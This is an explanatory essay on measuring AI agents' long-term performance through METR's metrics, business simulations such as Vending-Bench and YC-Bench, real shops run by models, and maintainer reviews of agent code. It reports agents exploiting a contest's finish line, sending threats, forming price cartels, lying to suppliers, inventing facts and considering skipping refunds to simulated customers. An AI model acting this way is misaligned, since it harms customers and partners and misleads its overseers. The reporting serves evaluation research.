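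At $2,500 for each 1%, people would have needed about $3,750 to match Opus 4.8's final result. METR estimates that all the human work on the speedrun cost about $250,000, and concludes that agents working alone had contributed very little to it.

The human cost is the least reliable number in this calculation. It leaves out the research papers behind some of the records and most of the time contestants spent thinking and talking. One contestant estimated that time at about 500 hours over a year, while METR's estimate for everyone's work on all 82 records is only 1,650 hours. METR therefore repeated the calculation with a lower and a higher cost. Dividing each horizon by the assumed cost gives the improvement at which agent and human match.

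| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8: horizon | Opus 4.8: improvement | GPT-5.5: horizon | GPT-5.5: improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

METR expects the improvement to be more stable than the horizon when the assumed cost of human labor changes. That holds if people are more expensive than METR thought, since raising the assumed cost from $2,500 to $10,000 multiplies both horizons by more than four and hardly changes the improvements. But if people are cheaper, the improvement for Opus 4.8 falls to about a tenth, and GPT-5.5 moves slightly ahead. The $14,400 figure is also larger than the $10,000 limit on a run, so using it presumably means assuming that Opus 4.8 would have found nothing more with the extra money.

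The quality of the improvements also matters. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He praised GPT-5.5's redesign of how the program loads data, but described most of the agents' work as fiddling with settings. He would have rejected several changes because they exploited the contest's exact finishing line.

Some features of the test probably made the agents look worse than they were. Running experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of most agents' costs, and METR thinks its software encouraged waste, though it doubts that cheaper experiments would have changed the horizons much. Agents had also helped to set the starting record, so it already included some of the improvements that agents find easily. However, a developer may have trained its model on this contest, which would have made the agent look better than it was,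 and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed whether it did.

Newer models might also do much better. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR did not test Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's long-running model found a new way to lower the learning rate, the size of the adjustments made during training, and later record-holders built on it. The result isn't directly comparable because that version of the contest counts training steps instead of time, but it suggests that persistent models can find more than small changes to settings.

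If an agent eventually outperforms people at every budget, the two curves will never cross and there will be no expenditure horizon. METR would then report what each 1% costs the agent, as it does for humans.

For now, the expenditure horizon fills two gaps in the time horizon by counting partial progress and making the agent's budget explicit. It still covers only agents working alone on problems where a single number measures success. A five-day run also takes up more than a third of a two-week window, which leaves little time to fix a fault and start again.

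The test does little to measure how AI systems handle delayed feedback, even though each test run lasts for days. METR chose the speedrun partly because progress on it is quick to check, and one training run takes less than two minutes. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants and could see how each one did before choosing the next.

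## Simulations that compress months into hours

In the NanoGPT speedrun, an agent learns within minutes whether a change worked. A *simulator* can run a shop's year almost as quickly. It is a program that keeps track of a small artificial world, including its date, stock, money and orders in transit. After each of the agent's actions, the program moves the date forward, works out what the customers, suppliers or markets did in the meantime, and gives the agent the results. Nobody has to wait three days for a three-day delivery.

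For an AI agent, a simulated delay is just the events between an action and its effect. If nothing happens for three months, the agent can skip them with one command and has nothing to ketrack of in the meantime. The delay becomes hard to handle when the agent makes hundreds of other decisions in between, or when randomness makes it unclear which decision caused the result. A simulator can reproduce both difficulties, but only if its designers build them in.

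### Vending-Bench

Backlund and Petersson, the founders of the AI safety testing company Andon Labs, built one of the earliest simulations of this kind. *Vending-Bench* (2025) had agents run a simulated vending machine. The founders chose an easy business so that a failure would more likely mean that the agent had lost track of what it was doing than that it lacked expertise.

The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It looks up products with a search engine, orders them from wholesalers by email, and instructs a second agent that does the physical work of stocking the machine, setting prices and collecting cash. Each tool moves the clock forward five minutes to five hours, and the agent can also skip to the next morning. It sees only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history but can save notes in a scratchpad and two databases. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the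 agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. Most runs took five to ten hours. OpenAI's o3-mini got furthest, reaching day 222, so its simulated clock probably ran at least roughly 500 times as fast as a real one.

Another model, GPT-4o, writes the wholesalers' replies, using information about real companies. A formula determines what customers buy. For each product, GPT-4o supplies a usual price, a base level of sales and a *price elasticity*, which is how strongly sales react to price. With an elasticity of −2, for example, a price 10% above the usual one cuts sales by 20%. The formula then adjusts for the day of the week, month, weather and variety of products, and adds random noise.

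The score is the agent's final net worth, which includes its cash, the money still in the machine, and unsold stock at the wholesale price. Each model had five runs. For comparison, one person with no prior knowledge of the task played for five hours.

| | Average net worth | Lowest net worth | Average day on which sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 |
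| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 67, when the run ended |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 |

Results varied widely between runs of the same model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet increased its net worth in three of five runs. In its best run, it tracked daily sales and kept to the same routine throughout. It also identified that weekends were busier, which the human player had missed. Gemini 1.5 Flash had an average gain only because of one good run, and its other four failed within days without a sale.

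The lowest scores make collapses look milder than they were, because the simulation's clock stops when an agent stops using tools, and no more daily fees are charged. Sonnet's worst result, $476, beats GPT-4o's average, but an agent that sold nothing and stopped after 12 days of fees would also end with $476.

Most collapses began with the same small misunderstanding. The agent received an email with an expected delivery date, tried to stock the machine that morning, and got an error because the goods didn't arrive until later in the day. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem. In its shortest run, Sonnet instead announced that the business had closed, treated the continuing $2 fee as a financial crime, and tried to report it to the FBI. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and sent legal threats with a one-second deadline. In its worst run, o3-mini spent about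 1,300 messages describing tool calls without making any. Agents rarely recovered, although Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business dead and, hundreds of messages later, worked out that the goods had arrived and started selling again.

Backlund and Petersson doubt that a full context window explains these collapses. Sonnet stopped selling an average of 51 days after its context filled up, and across nine models the correlation between the date the context filled and the date sales stopped was only 0.17. GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger context. The collapses look more like the runs in Sinha and colleagues' experiment, where one error made the next more likely. They are weak evidence about long-term planning, because an agent that can't wait until the afternoon for a delivery never reaches decisions whose effects take months to appear.

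### Vending-Bench 2

Andon Labs' second version always runs for a full simulated year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, this version adds dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is now only the money in the agent's account at the end, averaged over five runs. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to the summary *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*.

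Changing the score closed a loophole. In its most valuable run on the original test, Sonnet kept ordering new products while older ones sat in storage. The score counted all of that stock at cost, whether or not anyone would have bought it. Only one of the ten runs by Sonnet and o3-mini ended with more cash than it started with, and it wasn't the run with the highest net worth.

In the talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first, followed by GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5. The highest balances on his chart are around $10,000, about a sixth of the $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could earn. The gap to actual human performance is therefore uncertain.

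Petersson's team was surprised that the newer Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse than Opus 4.7. Petersson attributes the drop to Anthropic removing a part of the training meant to teach business skills. If he is right, a high score may partly reflect practice at business tasks, and the drop may not mean that Opus 4.8 is worse at long-term planning.

In a competitive version, several agents run neighbouring machines and can email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon undercut it. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182. Scores from this version can't be compared with single-player scores because they also depend on the agent's rivals.

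### A start-up with delayed rewards

In Vending-Bench, an agent that sets a bad price sees sales drop the next day. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) is designed to give slower feedback. The agent runs a simulated start-up for a year, with $200,000 and eight employees. It earns money by accepting contracts and finishing them on time, and a missed deadline costs 35% of the advertised fee. Every completed contract also raises the salaries of the employees who worked on it.

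Early choices of client affect the rest of the year. Working repeatedly for one client builds trust, which can halve the work in later contracts and unlock better-paid ones, but it slightly erodes trust with the other clients. For about a third of the clients, the simulator at least triples the work after the agent accepts a contract, so the deadline is almost impossible to meet. The agent has to infer from its own failures which clients these are.

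Suppose every contract pays $10,000, and the agent completes all the honest ones and none of the traps. If it chooses clients blindly, it earns on average:

⅔ × $10,000 − ⅓ × $3,500 = $5,500

If the model avoids the traps, it earns $10,000 per contract. But it has access to only the last 20 turns of its history, so it loses the names of bad clients unless it writes them in a scratchpad.

He et al. ran 12 models three times each. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $1.27 million on average, GLM-5 with $1.21 million and GPT-5.4 with just over $1 million. Seven models ended below their starting capital. The gap between strong and weak models appeared only after about 60 simulated days, so a test that covered only the first two weeks would have missed it.

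The scratchpads help explain the failures. In two-thirds of the runs, the model never recorded a client to avoid. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote down a rule to take one contract at a time, then accepted four on the next turn. Grok 4.20 noted that it had a month's money left, then took a contract from a client whose contracts it had never completed.

He et al. call use of the scratchpad the strongest predictor of success. That doesn't show that note-taking caused the success, because stronger models may take more notes. The 20-turn memory limit also influenced the results. With 30 turns, GPT-5.4 Mini's final funds rose by 123%, while GPT-5.4 did worse. All four models in this experiment got worse when the limit was raised past their best setting, so a longer memory did not always help.

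YC-Bench comes closer than Vending-Bench to testing whether an agent acts now for the sake of later outcomes. It also removes chance, since the same actions in the same simulated world always have the same results, so bad luck can't ruin a sound plan the way it could in a shop. But the agent never has to judge whether a bad month came from a mistake or from bad luck.

### What a simulated year leaves out

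A simulated year may contain hardly any decisions whose effects last a year. In *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), one agent starts with 40,000 yuan and runs 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days. Deliveries take about three days, and stock expires 30 or 90 days after it arrives. *AutoVend* compares the agent with a simple program that sets stock targets from the past 30 days' sales and restocks every week.

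| | Average final net assets (yuan) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309,000 |
| Simple program | 211,000 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148,000 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 92,000 |

The program beat four of the five models without anything like a 180-day plan, so doing well in this simulation seems to depend mostly on repeating a short cycle competently. The models also didn't improve with practice. In 13 of 15 runs, their assets grew more slowly near the end than near the start, although changes in weather and stock might account for some of that.

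Some simulations leave out the long-term consequences of an agent's decisions. Vending-Bench's sales formula doesn't account for customers' past experiences. An agent could leave the machine empty for a month and its customers would return as soon as it restocked, whereas in a real office some would have found another machine. YC-Bench does model loyalty, but its agent can't hire or fire anyone, so it never faces the consequences of a bad hire.

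Real data can fix only part of this. Shi and colleagues based their simulated customers on six months of sales from 99 real machines and tested the model on eight later weeks. Its estimate of total sales was within 0.7% of the real figure. For one machine in one week, the typical error was 47% of sales, somewhat better than the 56% from assuming that sales would continue as in the previous four weeks. However, the researchers chose the customers' sensitivity to price themselves and did not check it against real behaviour, so the most profitable price an agent can find in AutoVend depends on that choice.

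The simulated people are compliant, whereas a real wholesaler who received Haiku's threats would probably stop selling to it and might warn others. Rival agents in the competitive version can retaliate, but the episode ends after a year. Petersson says that agents there often formed price cartels and lied to suppliers about competing offers. In real life, such conduct might be profitable for a year and lead to prosecution in the third year. The simulation ends too early to include the prosecution, so it can make the conduct look like good long-term planning.

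The agent may also treat people differently because they are simulated. Petersson describes a run in which Claude Fable 5 considered skipping a customer's refund because customers were part of the simulation. That reasoning makes sense if the customers are simulated, but it makes the run poor evidence of how the model would treat a real customer.

**Too few runs.** Researchers gave each model five runs in Vending-Bench and three in both YC-Bench and AutoVend. Kimi K3's final assets in AutoVend had a standard deviation of 46% of their average. To know that average to within 10%, with 95% confidence, takes about

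(1.96 × 0.46 / 0.10)² ≈ 80 runs

Shi and colleagues' figures for earnings per dollar of computing imply that a run costs roughly $27 with Kimi K3 and $240 with GPT-6.1 Sol. Eighty runs of Kimi K3 would cost about $2,100, which many research groups could afford. Eighty runs of a model as erratic as Kimi K3 but as expensive as GPT-6.1 Sol would cost about $19,000. GPT-6.1 Sol was much steadier, so five runs would be enough to measure its average as precisely as eighty runs would measure Kimi K3's, though still far too few to reveal rare disasters.

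### A real shop

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs opened a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop for about a month. The model chose products, set prices and talked to customers on Slack. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop and acted as the wholesaler without telling the model.

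The shop lost money. Customers talked the agent into giving them discount codes and free goods, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. It passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. After an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers were getting the staff discount, it announced an end to discount codes but brought them back within days. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It also invented a conversation with a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs and claimed it would deliver goods in person wearing a blue blazer. It sent Anthropic's security team several alarmed emails before returning to normal.

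The second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic reports that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared as the agent's shop expanded to New York and London. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item and had a system for tracking customers. Anthropic found that one of the most useful changes was making the agent check prices and delivery times before it answered a request. A second agent, acting as chief executive, was less useful. It cut discounts by about 80% but tripled refunds, and it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

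The better results don't show how much the models had improved, because their tools, instructions and customers had changed too. Anthropic's staff had grown tired of haggling with the agent, but they found other ways to trick it, and it was still easy to fool. It was ready to bet on onion prices with an employee by fixing a price in advance and settling the difference from the actual price in January. It dropped the plan when someone mentioned that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. It also tried to hire a security guard for less than California's minimum wage.

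| What went wrong in the real shop | Had Vending-Bench shown it? |
|---|---|
| Acting on invented facts | Yes, agents insisted that goods had arrived when they hadn't |
| Escalating an imaginary emergency | Yes, Sonnet tried to contact the FBI |
| Pricing too low | Partly, GPT-4o mini outsold the human player but earned less |
| Giving in to customers' requests | No |
| Agreeing to unlawful deals | No |

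The original simulation could not have predicted that customers would talk the agent into giving goods away, because it modeled customers with a formula and they couldn't speak. A simulator's results cover only the situations its designers thought to include. Vending-Bench 2 drew on Andon Labs' experience with real machines, so the real-world trials have improved the simulation as well as tested it.

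### Real businesses in 2026

By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with sales of more than $14,000, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Petersson says the machines later became too easy for the models, so the company gave them larger businesses to run.

A shop in San Francisco, run by a succession of Claude models, opened on 4 March 2026 with about $100,000. By 22 June it had $66,612. Much of the drop was due to rent, which Petersson doesn't count against the models. But the shop took in only $17,194 from 512 sales, and running the models cost $15,744. A benchmark without computing costs would omit an expense almost as large as the shop's revenue.

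In Stockholm, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost about $6,000 running a café, before fixed costs. It ordered too much, and when a customer claimed to have a 99% discount, Gemini explained how to get the barista to apply the discount. Andon Labs replaced it with GPT-5.5, which was harder to manipulate and seemed to do better. Petersson cautions against a direct comparison, because Gemini ran the café during the rush of visitors and publicity after the opening.

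Running the café also revealed a mistake that could easily go unnoticed in a simulator. When Andon Labs asked GPT-5.5 to justify the opening hours, it answered that they were the best because it had made no sales outside them, but the café had never been open at any other time. A sensible owner might stay open late for a few weeks, accepting some losses, to find out whether anyone came. A simulator can test whether a model would try this only if its designers have decided how many customers would come at hours for which no real café has records.

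Andon Labs also gave models radio stations to run as businesses. Petersson says that whenever a station received money, such as $250 for an advertising slot, the model spent it almost immediately, often on new songs, and never made a clever long-term investment. This is some of the most direct evidence on long-term planning from any of the trials, but it rests on Petersson's interpretation of a few weeks of accounts, and nobody repeated the trial.

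Petersson calls this the "N=1 problem". An evaluator can't reopen the café in March with a different model and the same visitors. To get around this, Andon Labs copies a real business, including the agent's full history, and continues the copy in simulation as often as needed. The company first used the method after a Gemini model running a radio station played a Nazi marching song at a listener's request. It gave four models the same request 25 times each. Grok 4.3 played the song in more than 90% of trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 always refused.

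Petersson reports that agents in these copies show far fewer signs of suspecting a simulation, especially in the first few turns. This makes the method promising for measuring how often an agent makes a particular choice, but it is much less useful for measuring delayed effects, because everyone the agent deals with after the copy is made is simulated. If the copied café stayed open late every evening, its revenue six months later would depend on how many evening customers the programmers had assumed.

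## How test tasks differ from real work

Suppose a shop owner asks a programmer to fix the spreadsheet that tracks returned goods, and the job takes two hours. A test designer could turn this job into a task for an AI agent that would also take a person two hours. If the agent passed, the owner would still not know whether it could do the job in her shop.

The designer of a test task has to write down everything the agent needs. In real work, much of this may be unwritten. For example, a shop's accountant might copy one column of a spreadsheet into the tax return every quarter without anyone having written this down. Someone who has worked there for a year knows this and can find the old formulas at once. This kind of familiarity explains why METR's staff fixed problems in METR's code 5 to 18 times as fast as outside contractors did.

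The owner's request is also vaguer than a test instruction, whose meaning the test designer settles in advance. "The returns are a mess, can you sort them out?" might mean that the totals are wrong, or that she wants to know why so many coats come back.

The shop also changes while the agent is working. The accountant may be editing the same file, customers keep returning goods, and the courier may change the format of its reports halfway through the afternoon. In a passage Witkin quotes from METR's original paper, METR acknowledges that its test environments mostly stay the same unless the agent changes them, and that none of its tasks involve other autonomous agents. It also acknowledges that few tasks make the agent economise on a limited resource and very few penalise a single mistake. An agent that deletes the shop's spreadsheet may lose a year of records, whereas the same mistake in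 a test loses only one run.

A program can check the corrected totals, but it can't easily check whether the next person will understand the new formulas.

Real work is easier than a test in some ways. An agent can ask the person it works for a question, or hand over a job that is three-quarters done for someone else to finish. METR's tests give no credit for either. Real work is probably still harder overall, as METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* argued in July 2025, though METR did not know how large the gap was or whether it would stay at the same multiple as models improved. A few months earlier, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) noted that agents could not reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as that of a remote executive assistant.

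### Scoring tasks for messiness

Kwa and colleagues tried to find out how much these differences matter by looking for them in METR's suite. They listed 16 features that make real work harder than a tidy test, such as a novel situation, a limited resource, or real-time coordination with others. They gave each of the 104 HCAST and RE-Bench tasks one point for every feature it had.

The average task scored 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. The researchers estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

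Agents did worse on the messier tasks than the length of those tasks would predict. Each extra point of messiness was associated with a success rate about eight percentage points lower, and messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation that task length left unexplained. If the relationship stayed linear, the success rate on a task with a messiness score of 9 would be nearly 50 percentage points lower than on a task of the same length and average messiness. An agent that completed half of the average tasks would almost never complete the messier one. But this is a guess, because no task in the suite scored 9.

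Agents improved at about the same pace on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones, with no sign of a plateau, which is reassuring for anyone who relies on METR's trend. This suggests that messiness delays agents' progress without stopping it. However, the evidence covers only the tidy end of the scale, and the same researchers chose the messiness features and scored the tasks.

### Code that passes its tests

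METR had people inspect agents' work by hand to see what automatic grading misses. Its August 2025 research update on algorithmic and holistic evaluation used 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks took an experienced developer 1.3 hours on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each task, and its code passed the project's own tests 38% of the time.

None of the code was ready to *merge* (accept into the project's main version). The agent often wrote a correct solution but left out tests or documentation, ignored the project's formatting rules, or made the code hard to maintain. METR estimated that a developer would need 20 to 30 minutes to repair a solution that had passed, about a third of the time the whole task would have taken. An agent that scores zero by this standard could therefore still save its user some work. With only 18 tasks, a true acceptance rate of about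 15% is also plausible.

METR followed this with a larger study in March 2026, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real bugs and feature requests from open-source projects, and an agent passes a task if its change makes hidden tests succeed. METR asked four maintainers from three of those projects to review 296 changes written by AI agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. The maintainers said whether they would merge each change and, if not, why.

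The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. A maintainer might be stricter on one day than on another, or apply a newer standard to old code, so METR took 68% as the practical maximum. An agent with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50% on the adjusted scale.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests. Agents scored on average 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their work than when the automatic grader did. The maintainer-based scores also seemed to rise by 9.6 fewer percentage points a year, although METR considers that result only suggestive. If it holds up, automatic tests overstate how fast agents are improving as well as how well they perform.

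The agents had a single attempt with no feedback, whereas a human contributor would read the maintainer's comments and submit a better version. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a fundamental limit on what agents can do. Some of the rejected code might have needed only one sentence of instruction to fix. But an evaluator who wants to know whether an agent can work alone should still count that code as a failure.

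Rejections like these can reduce an agent's time horizon far more than its success rate. If maintainers turned down half of an agent's passing work at every task length, its success rate could never exceed 50%, and its 50% horizon would fall to almost nothing, even though it would still produce acceptable code for many long tasks. This effect matters for the records that companies have published of their own agents at work.

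### What OpenAI's researchers hand to agents

OpenAI's staff give agents real research tasks every day. The company's report *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimates that in October agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight, without anyone stepping in. In March the figures were 23% and 13%.

The human completion times for these tasks are estimates, as nobody timed a person doing them. OpenAI described the first version of its method in a September report with the same main title. An AI agent reviewed records of researchers' sessions and classified each task as a success or failure. OpenAI then sorted the tasks by how long it estimated a human would need. It left out sessions with an uncertain outcome and did not plot any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding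 Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI updated the method for the November comparison but still relied on estimated human effort.

This procedure could make the agents look better than they are. Uncertain outcomes are probably more common in open-ended work, so leaving them out favours jobs with a clear result. The classifier may also count work as successful when it only looks finished. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that apparently complete assignments can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. METR's maintainers found the same problem, and a classifier that reads a transcript may be no better at detecting it than an automatic test.

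Counting only unaided successes can underestimate what agents are able to do. A researcher may interrupt an agent because it is stuck or because she has just had a better idea. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention.

The kind of work also makes a large difference. These are OpenAI's estimates for August to October, some for broad categories and some for particular tasks within them:

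| Kind of work | Estimated success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code that serves finished models to users | 25% |

Differences in task length may explain some of this spread, if monitoring tasks are usually shorter than coding tasks. Even so, the 46% is an unreliable guide for someone who wants to hand over a particular two-hour job.

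When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work in September, very little of it was high-level planning. People still decided which research to pursue, so an agent that completes a four-hour coding task has helped with someone else's plan.

### Naam's 33-fold gap

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam uses these records to argue that benchmark-based charts badly mislead people about what agents can do. He puts the 80% time horizon for real research at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The corresponding estimates based on benchmarks are roughly nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. His figure for Google comes from a chart that Google DeepMind published with its model Gemini 4 Argon. The chart covers one period, so it doesn't show a trend.

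Those longer estimates are indirect. Naam starts from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Among the models METR had tested, the 80% horizon roughly doubled with every five points on the index, and Naam uses this pattern to estimate the horizons of newer models. Naam reads METR's chart as showing an 80% horizon of four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, and the increase from there to nine hours is a projection.

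The gap looks less extreme when measured in success rates. On METR's original suite, each doubling of task length cut the odds of success by about 45% on average. A benchmark curve with about that slope that crosses 80% at nine hours predicts 92% success on a task of just under three hours, the middle of OpenAI's shorter band on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI reports 46%. The same agents can therefore have a horizon 33 times shorter than the benchmarks predict while succeeding about half as often as predicted. The success rate is more useful to a shop owner deciding whether to hand over a three-hour job.

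Ordinary failures of quality could account for most of a gap this size, without any new weakness. METR's maintainers rejected about half of the code that passed automatic tests, and half of 92% is 46%. The match is partly luck, since the agents and tasks were different.

**Insiders are faster.** METR times people who are new to the code, and an OpenAI researcher who works on that code every day would need much less time for the same job. If OpenAI's estimates refer to insiders, 16 minutes on its scale may correspond to an hour or several hours on METR's. Naam accepts this but notes that the difference in speed was supposed to explain a gap of up to tenfold, and his gaps are larger. Dividing his gaps by the range METR measured on its own code leaves these gaps:

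| How much faster insiders are | Remaining gap at OpenAI | Remaining gap at Google |
|---|---|---|
| No faster | 33 times | 41 times |
| 5 times | 6.6 times | 8.2 times |
| 10 times | 3.3 times | 4.1 times |
| 18 times | 1.8 times | 2.3 times |

This reply could explain most of the gap, though not quite all of it, depending on whose time the companies estimated. OpenAI's September report refers only to the time "a human" would take. If the classifier estimated the time an ordinary skilled engineer would take, the adjustment would be much smaller or unnecessary.

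**Some requests can't succeed.** A researcher may ask for something ambiguous or impossible, or the agent's tools may break. Naam has already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for this, and he says the uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions much. But the 80% horizon is very sensitive to the share of requests that can't succeed, which nobody has measured precisely. Fitting METR's formula to OpenAI's two October figures, using the middle of each band, gives an 80% horizon of 16 minutes if every request could have succeeded. If 10% could never have succeeded, the horizon for the rest rises to 26 minutes, and if 20% could never have succeeded, it rises to 44. These estimates are crude because they rely on only two points and extend the curve to tasks far shorter than either band covers.

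**Researchers choose what to delegate.** Suppose a researcher gives an agent ten routine tasks in March and it completes six. By October it completes nine of the ten, so she also gives it ten harder tasks that she would previously have done herself, and it completes two. Its success rate has fallen from 60% to 55%, even though the agent has improved. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they assign, and its September report found that they were delegating longer and higher-level work over time. This shift probably makes progress look slower than it is. It is harder to guess how researchers' choices affect the success rate at any given time. They may keep the jobs they expect an agent to fail, which raises the rate, or delegate hopeless jobs because they lose nothing by trying, which lowers it.

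Naam's claim about growth is also less well supported than his claim about the gap. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict, but the same two-point calculation gives a different result for the 50% horizon.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
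| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On these figures, the 80% horizon hardly moved, but the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than the four months usually quoted for METR's chart. Agents improved mainly at long tasks, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length, and a flatter curve falls to 80% at a shorter task length. People who need reliable help are right to look at the 80% horizon, but it is a poor basis for saying that progress on real work has been slow.

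METR found in July 2025 that AI systems' time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer through its screen than for software and reasoning tasks, though they were growing at similar rates. On a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, it found no significant link between a job's price and whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. Since price roughly reflects how much work a job involves, task size may predict success much less well outside the tasks METR used to develop its method.

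Naam is probably right that nobody should read a benchmark horizon as the length of job an agent can do at work. Agents fail at real tasks far more often than their benchmark results suggest. His multiples are much less certain, because they compare a projected number with an extrapolated one, on scales that may refer to different people. Dividing every benchmark horizon by 33 would therefore also give misleading figures.

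### Work that only people can grade

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues added to METR's tests some judgement tasks that no program can grade. In one, a model had to design a new evaluation for AI systems, which is much of the METR staff's own work, and the staff scored the designs. In another, models had to score philosophical arguments. Both tasks are relevant to whether AI could take over AI research, where a bad choice of direction can waste months.

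According to Newsroom America, METR's staff did not consider a single AI-designed evaluation useful, and the models did worse than people at scoring arguments.

The models are improving at designing evaluations. METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This seems to conflict with the finding that no design was useful, but the bar may mark competent work rather than work METR would want to run. A competent evaluation can still repeat an existing one or measure something nobody needs to know.

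The results fit a common explanation of why agents are so much better at programming. Reinforcement learning has a model try a task many times and strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score. This works well when a program can check the answer within seconds, but much less well when success is vague or takes months to confirm. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that the recent speed-up was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that it may not extend to work that is harder to verify. If it doesn't, agents could reach very long horizons on software tasks but remain mediocre at deciding which software is worth writing.

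A year's progress on evaluation design is some evidence that judgement isn't completely separate from skill on checkable tasks, since training on those tasks may improve judgement somewhat too. But two coarse ratings aren't enough to measure how fast judgement is improving. Matt Putz, who worked on METR's update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them, but he thinks much more work is needed.

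When people grade models' work, they should also grade human work for comparison. METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the human-written code that their own projects had accepted. METR's staff might likewise find most of their colleagues' first ideas for evaluations useless, which would make the models' score of zero weaker evidence about the models' ability. The number of evaluation designs also matters. A model that produced a useful design 14% of the time could still plausibly produce none in 20 attempts.

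METR's staff also give their verdict soon after the work is done. Experts can recognise some bad designs at once, so their scores are better evidence about judgement than any automatic test. But they can't see how a design will perform in use. An evaluation they admired in November might prove worthless by the following summer because every new model gets around it in the same way.

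## Measuring effects on output over months

A more capable agent matters to a person, a firm or a laboratory only if it changes what they produce over months or years. *Uplift* measures this change by dividing what people produce with an AI system by what they would have produced without it over the same period. An uplift of 1.5 means they produced 50% more with the system.

Measuring AI's effect on output over six months requires knowing how much the same people would have produced without it. Nobody can observe that, so researchers estimate it by randomly withholding AI from some of the work, comparing the period with an earlier one, or asking people to guess.

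### Why faster tasks can add little to output

Suppose a programmer takes ten working days to add a returns page to the shop's website. An agent then lets her write code four times as fast.

| Part of the job | Without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing what the owner wants | 2 days | 2 days |
| Writing the code | 4 days | 1 day |
| Reviewing, testing and reworking it | 2 days | 3 days |
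| Waiting for the accountant's approval | 2 days | 2 days |
| Total | 10 days | 8 days |

The coding goes four times as fast, but the job as a whole goes only 1.25 times as fast. If coding takes up a fraction *c* of a job, and AI makes it *s* times as fast without changing anything else, the job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *c*) + *c*/*s*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Here *c* is 0.4 and *s* is 4, which gives 1.43. Even instant coding could not raise the figure above 1 / 0.6, or 1.67. The extra day of review, which the programmer needs because she didn't write the code herself, lowers the figure from 1.43 to 1.25.

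She could use the two days of waiting to start another job. But if the accountant has time to approve only two changes a month, the shop gets two changes a month with or without the agent.

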